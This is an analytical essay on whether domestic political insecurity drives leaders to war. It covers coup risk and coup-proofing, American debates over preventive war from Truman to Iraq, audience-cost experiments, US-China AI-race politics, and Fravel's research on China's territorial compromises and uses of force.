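Smith used corruption as a measure of what supporters receive and found more coups when corruption was either lower or higher than a country's circumstances would predict. If that is right, a single index of coup risk groups together leaders who could gain from a war and leaders whom a war would endanger.

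### Measuring a danger that leaders try to prevent

Researchers can count coups, but they can't directly observe how likely one was. Belkin and Schofer pointed out in 2003 that coups may be rare because nobody wants one, or because the ruler has made them too hard to carry out even though many people do. They therefore built their index of coup risk from background conditions. This avoids assuming that every dictatorship without coups has a low risk of one, but the conditions may affect war in other ways. For example, the index measures civil society by the number of international non-governmental organisations, and a country with few of them may be isolated and on bad terms with its neighbours for reasons unrelated to any threat from its army.

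Researchers largely disagree on which conditions to include when estimating the risk of a coup. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* tested 66 proposed causes on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, using more than three million versions of the statistical model. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were among the few consistently associated with coups across those versions.

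It's also uncertain how well coup-proofing protects rulers. *Rethinking Coup Risk* describes the evidence on rival armed forces as mixed, with some studies finding that they reduce coup risk and others finding no such effect. The findings may differ because researchers measure different things. Erica De Bruin's research, as Hamilton College describes it, found that rival forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because they give some soldiers a reason to resist, but this doesn't necessarily prevent attempts. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer but leaves the underlying risk high. If so, a ruler with a divided army may still fear a coup enough to want a foreign distraction, and his caution abroad would come mainly from his army's weakness.

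Dividing an army can itself provoke a coup, since officers may act before they lose their power. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from this problem and emphasises timing, as Koga did for purges. Because rulers don't divide their armies at random moments, it is hard to say what the division caused. For example, a failed coup may give a ruler the chance to break up the army, and he may keep out of foreign disputes for the next few years because he is busy at home.

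Plans for war could also produce Powell's pattern. A ruler who intends to attack a neighbour has reason to unify his forces first, as Saddam did in 1987 before his final offensives against Iran. Countries with undivided armies would then start more disputes, even if none of their rulers was using war to prevent a coup.

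## Are leaders punished at home for letting a rival get ahead?

A leader can lose support by doing nothing while a rival grows stronger, and might start a preventive war to avoid that. Most research on leaders and war, however, measures what happens to those who fight.

Leaders can be punished at home for letting a rival get ahead only if voters or elites notice the rival's gain and blame the leader for it. Voters or elites needn't be enthusiastic about war, but the leader must lose less support by attacking than by standing by.

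Suppose a president has a 60% chance of re-election if a rival's progress doesn't become an issue, and a 40% chance if voters blame the president for it. Voters have an 80% chance of noticing the progress and, if they notice, a 50% chance of blaming the president. If the president does nothing, the chance of re-election is then 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.52, or 52%.

Suppose also that a successful attack would raise the president's chance of re-election to 65% and a failed one would cut it to 30%. An attack that is 70% likely to succeed then gives the president a 54.5% chance of re-election. That is better than doing nothing and risking blame, but worse than the 60% chance the president would have if inaction carried no such risk, so the president has reason to attack only if inaction risks blame. If the attack is only 50% likely to succeed, the chance of re-election falls to 47.5%, and even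 a president who fears blame should hold back. Presidents also have other options. If a large increase in military spending would restore the chance of re-election to 57%, it would be better than attacking in both cases.

### The Soviet bomb and the "loss" of China

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Chinese Communists took power that October. Republicans accused Harry Truman's administration of losing China. In February 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy began claiming that communists had infiltrated the State Department.

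Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build more atomic bombs. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A Wasting Asset* that such thinking was surprisingly common in the American government in these years. The idea became a public controversy in August 1950, two months into the Korean War, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called on Americans to become "aggressors for peace". Days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. He lost his post, and Truman declared that preventive wars were the weapons of dictators. Pace argues in *What Are We Waiting For?* that many supporters of the idea didn't know how few atomic bombs the United States had or what using them would involve.

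Most Americans agreed with Truman. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone 2003) cites a Gallup poll from July 1950 in which 15% wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union and 79% did not. In August 1954, 13% told Gallup that the country should go to war while it still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 76% disagreed. Yet two months later, 64% thought a major war with the Soviet Union was bound to come sooner or later. Many people evidently expected a war but didn't want their government to start it, though the pollsters didn't ask them why.

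Truman's advisers had anticipated this reaction. In April 1950, a team under the State Department official Paul Nitze wrote *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper. It predicted that Americans would "probably rally" behind a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, but that many would doubt it was just. So a president might gain support at first and lose it as the war went on. The team also doubted that the attack would work, because they thought atomic bombing alone wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender and its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

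Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in 1953, took preventive war more seriously in private. He worried that an endless arms race would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship at home, and he wondered whether Americans had a duty to future generations to fight at the best moment. By the end of 1954 he had rejected the idea. He expected Soviet retaliation to kill millions of Americans, and he didn't see how Congress could debate a surprise attack in secret. In Silverstone's account, fear of being blamed by voters had little to do with his interest in preventive war or his decision against it.

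It's hard to say how much the loss of China hurt the Democrats. They lost 28 House seats and five Senate seats in 1950, but a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Two of the defeated senators were Millard Tydings, who had led an investigation into McCarthy's charges, and Scott Lucas, the Democratic leader. Many politicians concluded that McCarthy could end careers. The political scientist Nelson Polsby later examined the election results and found little sign that he could.

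By 1952 the Republicans were campaigning against "Korea, communism and corruption". The Korean War had become a stalemate, and Eisenhower promised to go there and look for a way to end it. He could appeal both to voters who were angry about communist gains and to those who were tired of fighting communists.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

Five years later, Eisenhower was the one accused of letting the Soviet Union get ahead. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, using a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Democrats soon warned of a "missile gap", and John Kennedy made the charge part of his 1960 presidential campaign.

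The missile gap didn't exist. Photographs from U-2 spy flights gave Eisenhower reason to doubt it, but he didn't want to reveal the flights by publishing the evidence. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. Voters can therefore blame a leader for a rival's gain that never happened if the leader can't safely publish the evidence against it.

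The elections don't show how many voters punished Republicans for letting the Soviet Union get ahead. Republicans lost 48 House seats in 1958, but the country had just been through a sharp recession. Kennedy won the popular vote in 1960 by only about 0.2 percentage points, so almost any issue in the campaign, including the missile gap, could have decided the result.

Kennedy and other Democrats who accused Eisenhower of complacency wanted more missiles, better scientific education and a larger space programme, but they didn't ask him to bomb Soviet launch sites. Eisenhower could meet some of their demands without risking a war, and in 1958 he signed laws that created NASA and gave federal money to science teaching.

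### The strike on China's nuclear programme

President Kennedy feared that a Chinese atomic bomb would weaken the American position in Asia. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to show how seriously his administration considered using force to stop it. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, but doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the sites without being shot down.

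Kennedy was under some public pressure to act. The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that autumn that destroying the Chinese facilities would be technically easy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less confident. In April they had advised that it was unrealistic to use open force to make China sign a nuclear test ban, because China might not keep to the treaty. They also warned that if the United States acted alone, China might well retaliate and the war might spread. In December they produced a plan for conventional air attacks, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

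Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then questioned whether the danger justified an attack. He argued that a few Chinese bombs wouldn't change the balance of power, because the United States would remain far stronger and China's leaders were cautious about using force. An attack might delay the programme by only four or five years and might miss some sites. American intelligence was poor. Analysts expected China to use plutonium and focused on a suspected reactor at Baotou, while a plant at Lanzhou was producing the enriched uranium for the first bomb. In August 1964 they still thought a test before the end of the year was unlikely.

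By then Lyndon Johnson was president and running for election against Barry Goldwater, a Republican who favoured a more aggressive foreign policy. He joked to a reporter that he couldn't let Goldwater and "Red China" get the bomb at the same time. But on 15 September, seven weeks before the election, he approved his advisers' recommendation to let the test happen rather than make an unprovoked attack alone. They left open acting with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest.

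If fear of blame pushes presidents towards preventive attacks, that fear should be strongest just before an election. Burr and Richelson think the 1964 election probably made inaction more attractive, since Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace. They don't claim the election decided the matter, because Johnson also wanted to avoid war with China for its own sake.

His administration also tried to stop the test from looking like an American failure. On 29 September a State Department spokesman said that the test might happen soon and that China was a long way from being able to deliver a bomb. China tested its first bomb on 16 October, the day after news broke that Khrushchev had fallen from power. Johnson won 61% of the vote on 3 November. The test, 18 days before the election, did him no obvious harm, but Goldwater was an unusually weak opponent, so the result doesn't prove that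 voters never punish inaction.

Johnson took more care to avoid blame later, when doing so cost only money. In 1967 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a missile defence system to protect the United States from a small Chinese attack. Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon at the time, later wrote that Johnson also wanted to stop Republicans from accusing him, before the 1968 election, of allowing an "ABM gap" in anti-ballistic missiles.

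### Johnson's fear of losing Vietnam

Johnson had experienced the politics of losing China firsthand. He became the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate in January 1951, after Lucas and his deputy both lost their seats in the 1950 elections. In retirement, Johnson told his biographer Doris Kearns that Truman had lost his effectiveness when the communists took over China, and that losing Vietnam would have been even worse for his own presidency.

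By then Johnson had an interest in making the war sound unavoidable, but White House recordings show that he was already worried in 1964. In May he told his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for and didn't think the United States could get out. The same day he suggested to Senator Richard Russell that Congress would impeach a president who ran away.

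Some people around Johnson thought the danger was smaller. In February 1965 the vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, wrote to him that after their landslide victory this was the year they could leave Vietnam at the least political risk. Johnson still escalated the war, but the historian Fredrik Logevall argues that he had considerable freedom to avoid it, because many senior Democrats privately doubted that it was worth fighting.

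Vietnam is the best of these cases for the claim that fear of blame leads to war, although Johnson's concern for American credibility abroad is a competing explanation. But the United States fought to save an ally, not to wage a preventive war against China, the rising power. When Johnson escalated in 1965, he deliberately avoided steps that might bring China into the war. He worried about being called weak in Asia, but that December he was bombing North Vietnam and leaving China's nuclear sites alone.

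### What does the public punish?

Political scientists have used survey experiments to study a related form of blame called audience costs, the support a leader loses by making a threat and then backing down. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that this loss combines two penalties. People may dislike the inconsistency, but some also dislike the leader for having threatened force at all.

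Suppose 60% of people approve of a president who stays out of a crisis, 50% approve of one who has just made a threat, and 40% approve of one who makes a threat and then backs down. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would attribute the whole 20-point drop to backing down, although the threat alone lowered approval by 10 points. A president who has never promised to stop a rival's weapons programme avoids both penalties by leaving the programme alone.

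This changes when a leader has made a promise. In the experiment in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, presidents lost support for failing to carry out a threat and for entering a conflict they had promised to avoid, but they lost more for the unfulfilled threat. Kennedy had publicly called the Chinese programme menacing and said he would like to take steps against it. Johnson made no such public statements, so he had less to back down from when he let the test go ahead.

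Besides consistency, voters may care about whether a leader seems competent. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post by a co-author of the research it describes, reports that this matters more to people than how the leader manages the country's reputation. If so, inaction is most dangerous for a leader when it looks like negligence, though a failed attack also looks incompetent and usually does more damage.

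A leader can't easily take credit for even a successful preventive war, because voters can see its casualties but not the worse war that would otherwise have happened. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, and he explained this by pointing to that difficulty and to citizens' moral objections.

Silverstone thinks the American debate over Iraq in 2002 undermines the idea that democracies can't wage preventive war. George W. Bush argued for attacking before Iraq could acquire nuclear weapons, and 77% of senators and 69% of representatives voted to authorise the war. Most supporters linked Iraq to the danger of terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction, a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

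Members of Congress also had reason to fear blame for opposing a war that went well. Only ten Democratic senators had voted for the Gulf War of 1991, which ended in a quick victory, but 29 voted for war in 2002. Iraq was far weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons, so the attack seemed likely to succeed. Truman and Johnson could not have promised voters a quick victory over the Soviet Union or China.

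### How many people does a president have to satisfy?

In her 2024 book *The Insiders' Game*, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues that democratic leaders deciding on war worry less directly about voters than about elites, especially legislators, military commanders and senior officials. These elites can obstruct a policy or criticise it in public, and voters who know little about foreign affairs take cues from them. A president can win them over one at a time, for example by giving a general more troops or helping a senator with another bill.

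If Saunders is right, the effective winning coalition for an American war may be a few hundred people rather than tens of millions of voters. Selectorate theory expects elected leaders to be careful because they have too many supporters to buy off individually, but on decisions about war they may be able to buy off enough of those few hundred. Voters still matter, partly because elites try to anticipate how voters will react, but elites may be able to delay or soften the punishment.

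Saunders also argues that insiders make it harder for dovish presidents to stay at peace. Because hawks suspect them of weakness, these presidents may fight just enough to avoid the accusation and end up in an inconclusive war. Johnson's policy in Vietnam looks much like this. He feared for his domestic programme, which needed votes in Congress, and he gave his generals part of what they asked for.

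Insiders can protect a cautious president too. In April 1951 Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy of confining the war to Korea and wanted to attack targets in China. Polls showed that most Americans disapproved of the dismissal. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff backed Truman in the Senate hearings that followed, and their chairman, Omar Bradley, testified that a wider war with China would be "the wrong war". Truman remained unpopular, but he didn't have to widen the war. If the chiefs had sided with MacArthur, Truman would have found it much harder to hold back.

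### Falling behind China in AI

American politicians already talk about AI much as they once talked about the missile gap. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" and Donald Trump called it a wake-up call. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, cited the release when criticising Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had held back American companies. In July the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

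Trump soon faced similar accusations himself. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are among the more powerful AI chips, to approved customers in China. Democrats such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of helping China catch up. In January 2026, a week after the Commerce Department issued rules allowing such sales, the Republican-controlled House Foreign Affairs Committee voted by a large majority for a bill that would let Congress block them. The prospect of criticism from his own party evidently hadn't deterred Trump from allowing the sales.

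Voters seem less concerned about speed. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted fewer rules and the fastest possible development. Gallup didn't ask how people would feel if China took the lead, and some would probably change their minds. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though the moratorium's supporters argued that conflicting rules would help China. Many senators had other concerns, such as child safety and states' rights, but they clearly didn't expect voters to punish them for slowing the race.

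Politicians in these disputes blame each other for China's progress in AI, but that isn't evidence that anyone would reward a president for attacking China to stop it. The remedies proposed in Washington are mostly export controls, more data centres and lighter regulation, much as Kennedy proposed building more missiles to close the missile gap. Proposals to strike AI facilities have come from outside electoral politics.

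Voters may also find it harder to notice that a rival has pulled ahead in AI than that it has tested a nuclear weapon. American stations detected China's bomb test at once. A company or government could build a much more capable AI system and keep it secret for months. Intelligence officials and executives at AI companies would probably learn of it before the public did, and a president deciding what to do would hear from them first.

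## Has insecurity at home led China's Communist Party to use force?

No Chinese leader has to win a national election, but each needs other people's support to stay in office. On paper, the full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee elect the general secretary, the Politburo and the Politburo's Standing Committee. After the 2022 party congress, the Central Committee had 205 full members, the Politburo about two dozen and the Standing Committee seven. Before Xi Jinping's rule, according to ChinaFile's *China: The Struggle at the Top*, each provincial-level government had two seats in the Central Committee, and the armed forces had two in the Politburo.

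In practice, senior leaders settle the names in advance and the Central Committee approves them, but its members still have some influence. Susan Shirk, who called these officials a selectorate years before the selectorate model of war appeared, described a system of "reciprocal accountability" in *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993). Party leaders appoint the provincial secretaries, ministers and generals who fill most of the Central Committee, and the Central Committee elects the party leaders, so each side has some power over the other's careers. In the 1980s, politicians who hoped to succeed Deng Xiaoping competed for the support of provincial officials by letting provinces keep more of their revenue.

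If the Central Committee voted freely, a leader would need 103 of its 205 members, and a defector would have about an even chance of a place in the next coalition. The real winning coalition is probably much smaller, and no outsider knows its size. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, argue that the coalition's composition matters at least as much as its size. They point out that the theory implies every communist country should look like North Korea, yet China's small elite has overseen decades of rapid growth. The same objection applies to war. A coalition of coastal officials whose provinces live on exports has more to lose from fighting than a coalition of the same size made up of generals and security chiefs.

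Most scholars think Xi has weakened whatever hold these people had over their leader. He had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. In *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018), Shirk describes this as a return to personalistic rule after three decades of rules meant to prevent another Mao. *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (2021) argues that those rules never really governed elite politics. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao and the Origin of Xi Jinping's Strongman* (2023) raises a puzzle for both views, because it's unclear which members of the elite backed Xi's rise or why they would have helped a man who then took power from them.

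### Threats to the party and threats to its leader

In *Accountability in One-Party Government*, Gilli and Li (2014) model Chinese politics and distinguish the risk that the selectorate will depose the leader from the risk that citizens will revolt. A revolt threatens everyone in the winning coalition, so it can draw them closer to the leader, while a challenge from colleagues threatens only the leader and may leave the party unharmed.

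Since Mao's death, three party leaders have lost power to their colleagues, none of them because of a foreign defeat. Hua Guofeng lost a contest with Deng and formally gave up the chairmanship in 1981. Party elders forced out Hu Yaobang in 1987, blaming him for being too lenient with student protesters, and removed Zhao Ziyang in 1989 for opposing using the army against demonstrators in Tiananmen Square. Hua and Hu kept seats in the party's leading bodies, but Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest. These cases would give a general secretary more reason to worry about losing control of protests than about losing a border skirmish.

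### When China compromised and when it fought

In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel found that China tended to compromise over territory when the party was threatened at home. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if threatened parties fought foreigners to rally their people. He examined all 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949 and found that it had offered substantial compromises in 17, usually accepting less than half of the contested land. In a companion article, *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008), he counted 16 uses of force in six disputes. The table combines the two counts.

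| Kind of dispute | Disputes | Disputes in which China offered a compromise | Disputes in which China used force | Uses of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land frontiers | 16 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Other offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 23 | 17 | 6 | 16 |

Most of the compromises came during or soon after serious trouble at home. After a revolt in Tibet peaked in 1959, China offered concessions to Burma, Nepal and India. After the famine of the Great Leap Forward and unrest in Xinjiang in 1962, it settled with North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, it reached agreements with the Soviet Union and Laos and opened talks with Vietnam. During separatist violence in Xinjiang in the 1990s, it compromised with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan.

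In Fravel's explanation, doing nothing is usually a leader's safest option in a territorial dispute, because war is risky and giving up land looks weak. But an unsettled claim keeps relations with the neighbour bad, which becomes a serious problem when rebels can shelter across the border. China therefore traded land for help. Nepal allowed it to conduct limited operations against Tibetan rebels on Nepalese soil, and Kazakhstan later sent suspected separatists back. The Central American presidents whom Chiozza and Goemans studied had a similar problem with exiles in neighbouring countries, but often invaded to solve it.

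Chinese documents support this account. In January 1960 the Politburo Standing Committee agreed to settle the Indian border through mutual concessions and to take the same approach to other borders. That May, General Staff regulations said that stabilising the south-west required stability outside China as well as inside it. China made its first offers before Moscow withdrew its advisers in July 1960, which weakens the main rival explanation, that China wanted friends against the Soviet Union.

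Some of the concessions were easier to make than their size would imply. China kept only about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed in the Pamir mountains of Tajikistan, but the claim dated from the late nineteenth century, and few Chinese citizens would have noticed the loss. The 1991 agreement with the Soviet Union grew out of an offer that Mikhail Gorbachev had made in 1986, three years before Tiananmen. Fravel also lists three compromises that internal threats don't explain, including the transfer of a small island to North Vietnam in 1957 to help it against the United States. China made no compromises during the chaos of the Cultural Revolution between 1966 and 1969, though Fravel points out that Mao had created that chaos deliberately and that the foreign ministry had partly stopped working.

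Internal trouble encouraged compromise, but it doesn't seem to have made force any rarer. In 1962, for example, China made concessions to several neighbours and went to war with another. In Fravel's account, the troubled periods were roughly 1959 to 1962, 1966 to 1969 and 1989 to the late 1990s, about a third of the years he studied. Six of the 16 uses of force, a little over a third, began in those periods. But there are few cases, and the dates of the periods are debatable.

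### Fighting to stop a decline

Fravel attributes China's uses of force to changes in its position in each dispute. That position depends on how much of the disputed land China holds and how much military power it can use there. When an opponent improved its own position, for example by moving in troops or occupying empty land, Chinese leaders became more pessimistic about getting what they wanted through talks and more willing to use force.

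In the South China Sea, the Philippines occupied five islands and reefs in the Spratly group in 1970 and 1971, and South Vietnam took six more in 1973. China claimed them all but held none, and its navy couldn't yet operate that far south. But it could reach the Paracel Islands, and in January 1974 it drove South Vietnamese forces out of the part they held. Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines occupied another 15 features in the Spratlys between 1980 and 1988, and China seized its first six there in 1988.

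As Fravel notes, this reasoning is close to the logic of preventive war. But the decline he describes is local, so China could be growing stronger overall while its position weakened on one mountain range or reef. Its aims were also usually limited, and by his estimate it used force to seize less than 3% of the territory it has disputed. A government that wanted to remove a growing threat for good would have to destroy the rival's forces or hold the land. China often attacked to show that it would resist further pressure, and then stopped.

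In the bargaining model, an attack meant to show resolve corrects an opponent's mistaken belief that China won't fight, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem behind preventive war. Several Chinese attacks seem to have been meant both to show resolve and to halt a decline. The distinction matters because another government can sometimes correct a mistaken belief without a war. In June 1962 China moved five divisions to its coast because it expected an invasion from Taiwan. An American diplomat in Warsaw then told his Chinese counterpart that the United States had no intention of supporting one, and the crisis passed.

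A weakness of the theory is that almost any dispute contains something that could count as a decline. Fravel's list includes road building and elections as well as troop movements, and a researcher who already knows that China attacked will usually find one of them. Fravel reduces this problem by also examining declines that China didn't answer with force. In 1959, China let South Vietnam evict its fishermen from part of the Paracels because the Chinese navy was too weak to respond. He concedes that the theory doesn't explain three Chinese assaults on Vietnamese-held hills in the 1980s, and that the evidence on the occupation of Mischief Reef in 1994 is unclear.

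### Mao and the shelling of 1958

The best evidence that domestic politics led China to use force comes from the second Taiwan Strait crisis. On 23 August 1958 Chinese artillery began a sustained bombardment of Jinmen, which lies just off the mainland but was held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists on Taiwan. Mao was launching the Great Leap Forward, which required peasants to give up their land and work extremely hard for distant rewards. Thomas Christensen argued in *Useful Adversaries* (1996) that Mao wanted a tense confrontation abroad so that people would accept these sacrifices. That September, Mao told officials that international tension could help mobilise the population.

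Fravel accepts that this explains why the shelling began in late August, but not why China was preparing to shell the island. In March 1957 China had learned that the United States would base nuclear-capable missiles on Taiwan. Talks between American and Chinese ambassadors broke down that December. In January 1958 the air force submitted plans to move aircraft to the coast, and in April commanders in Fujian province submitted a plan for the bombardment. Two days after the shelling began, Mao said its main purpose was to test American resolve.

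Even if Christensen is right about the whole crisis, the party wasn't using force to survive a threat to its rule. The famine hadn't begun, and Mao was near the height of his confidence. He wanted more from the public than obedience, and a foreign enemy helped him ask for it. Leaders with ambitious plans that demand a lot from the public can have this motive even when they are entirely secure in office.

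### India, 1962

China was in far worse condition when it attacked India on 20 October 1962. The famine caused by the Great Leap had killed 20 to 30 million people. More than 60,000 Kazakhs had fled from Xinjiang to the Soviet Union that spring, and the army had only just suppressed the revolt in Tibet. Mao had withdrawn from daily policymaking while Liu Shaoqi and Deng tried to repair the economy.

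China's strategic motive came from India's "forward policy" of setting up posts on disputed land, some of them behind Chinese positions. In the spring and summer of 1962, India built 36 posts in the western sector of the border and occupied about 3,000 square kilometres. But the Indian government was responding to a decline in its own position. By late 1961 its intelligence service had counted as many as 21 new Chinese posts, which controlled 4,600 square kilometres. Each government believed that by advancing it was defending land it already owned.

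Several Chinese accounts describe the decision to attack India. The General Staff officer Lei Yingfu reported to the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces, that holding back was no longer enough to stop the Indian advance. By early October, India had refused talks without preconditions for a third time, and on 8 October the General Staff issued an advance order for the attack. According to a participant, Mao told a Politburo meeting ten days later that a counterattack would stabilize the border and allow a peaceful settlement. A diplomat remembered him hoping for ten years of quiet. After a second offensive in November, China withdrew from most of the land it had taken.

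Domestic weakness contributed to China's use of force, but not because its leaders needed a distraction. Fravel (2023), in *The myth of Chinese diversionary war*, argues that Chinese leaders become more sensitive to foreign pressure when they are in trouble at home, because they expect other countries to take advantage. In June 1962, for example, Premier Zhou Enlai complained that the Americans, Chiang and the Soviet leaders were all exploiting China's difficulties.

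Much of this evidence comes from memoirs and official histories published decades later, whose writers had little reason to record it if Mao also wanted to recover his standing. He had criticised himself in front of thousands of officials in January 1962 and returned to the centre of politics at a party meeting that September, so a victory would have suited him. But nothing in these accounts suggests that he chose war for that reason, and the Indian posts are enough to explain why China attacked where it did.

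### The Soviet border, 1969

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Attacking a nuclear superpower was extremely risky, and later that year the Soviet Union hinted that it might use nuclear weapons.

China was emerging from the most violent years of the Cultural Revolution, and the party was about to hold its Ninth Congress, which opened in April and named the defence minister, Lin Biao, as Mao's successor. The historian Danhui Li contends that Mao authorised the ambush to unite the party at the congress and end the radical phase of the Cultural Revolution. Fravel replies that if Mao had wanted a distraction, he would have attacked in 1967, when he had to use the army to restore order in many provinces. That reply is incomplete, because a leader may want a foreign enemy most when he is trying to end a struggle, and Mao was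 not yet ready to end this one in 1967.

The strategic motive is easier to document. The Soviet Union had doubled the number of its infantry divisions in the region, and its border troops had patrolled more aggressively since 1967. In August 1968 it invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. According to the historian Yang Kuisong, the plan for an ambush started with the provincial military command and reached Beijing for approval early in 1969. A plan that started with local commanders fits a border quarrel better than a scheme to manage the congress, although Mao may have approved it partly for its political use.

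### Vietnam, 1979

Fravel leaves China's invasion of Vietnam on 17 February 1979 out of his 16 cases because he thinks territory had little to do with it. Vietnam had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in November 1978, and in December it had invaded Cambodia, whose government China supported. China wanted to punish Vietnam and discourage Soviet expansion in South-East Asia. It suffered heavy losses and withdrew within a month, and Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for another ten years.

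The party was more stable than it had been for years, but its leadership was changing. The historian Xiaoming Zhang dates the decision to prepare for war with Vietnam to early December 1978, during a long party conference at which Deng was gaining the upper hand over Hua Guofeng. Some scholars think the war helped Deng strengthen his authority over the army. American records of his visit to Washington in late January show a different concern, that China had to teach Vietnam a lesson. Jimmy Carter advised him against it, but he went ahead. The Chinese minutes that might show how he argued for war to his colleagues remain closed.

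Deng's position improved after the 1979 war with Vietnam, even though the army had performed badly against a smaller country and Vietnam hadn't given way. He used the army's failings to argue for modernising it, and in 1981 he became chairman of the Central Military Commission. Selectorate theory predicts that a leader with a small coalition can survive a disappointing war, as Deng did, though the party could also present this one as a success.

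### Protests, share prices and public opinion

Case studies can mislead if researchers pick famous wars and ignore quiet years. Alastair Iain Johnston's *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998) compared unrest in one year with militarised disputes in the next. It is generally read as finding little link between the two, and Fravel cites it as further evidence against the diversionary theory. But Johnston's protest data stop in 1982, so they miss Tiananmen, and his dispute data include disputes that other states started. Counts of protests in Mao's China are also bound to be poor.

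Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* reports contrary evidence from a study of more than 3,000 interactions between China and the United States from 1990 to 2010. The study found that the Chinese government was twice as likely to start a dispute after the Shanghai stock exchange fell by 5% to 15%. Only 9% of Chinese households held shares there in 2011, and the index was unrelated to growth or unemployment. Falling prices would therefore have hurt the elite much more than the general public. If so, leaders may pick quarrels when their own coalition is unhappy, which threatens them rather than the party.

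But falls of that size occurred in a quarter of all months, while Fravel counts only two uses of force in those two decades, so most of the disputes must have been small. A government that complains loudly about the United States when shares fall may have no intention of fighting. Between June 2015 and February 2016 the index lost almost 45%, and no violent crisis followed.

Survey experiments suggest why angry words may be enough to satisfy the Chinese public without the use of force. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported in 2019 that Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened to use force. But vague threats raised approval even when nothing followed, and so did the argument that China should hold back now to succeed later. In *Can China Back Down?* (2017), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that public disapproval of backing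 down depended on the reason the government gave, and that appeals to China's peaceful character or its need for economic growth could reduce it. A Chinese leader who controls the news can choose among these reasons more freely than an American president can.

*Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* tested the diversionary idea directly by reminding Chinese respondents of the coronavirus or an economic slowdown. The reminders had strong effects of their own, but it found no sign that discontent at home and a foreign dispute combined in the way the theory requires.

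None of these surveys questioned members of the Politburo or the high command. Public anger matters to a general secretary mainly if it turns into protest or if a rival can use it. The fall of Hu Yaobang suggests that colleagues pay attention to both. A leader whom the public forgave for a retreat could therefore still lose the army's support.

### Taiwan and an insecure leader

China's record of compromise is least reassuring on Taiwan. China has never offered to give up any part of its claim, in good times or bad, and Fravel thinks few threats could be large enough to change that. The party has made unification part of its justification for ruling, so a concession there meant to calm one kind of unrest could provoke another.

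Still, China's uses of force over Taiwan have followed changes in the island's relations with the United States more closely than unrest on the mainland. China held missile tests near the island in 1995 and 1996 after the United States granted a visa to Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui. When Lee described relations across the strait as "state-to-state" in 1999, Bill Clinton telephoned Jiang Zemin to say that American policy hadn't changed, and China didn't use force. China also held large exercises around Taiwan in December 2025, less than two weeks after the United States announced a record arms sale to the island.

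A weak economy could make such moves more dangerous by convincing Chinese leaders that others are exploiting their problems. In September 2012, as the party prepared to hand power to Xi, Japan's government bought three of the disputed Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu. China began regular patrols around them and allowed anti-Japanese protests. Fravel thinks its leaders saw the purchase as an attempt to take advantage of a difficult succession. They wanted to look firm but did not use force.

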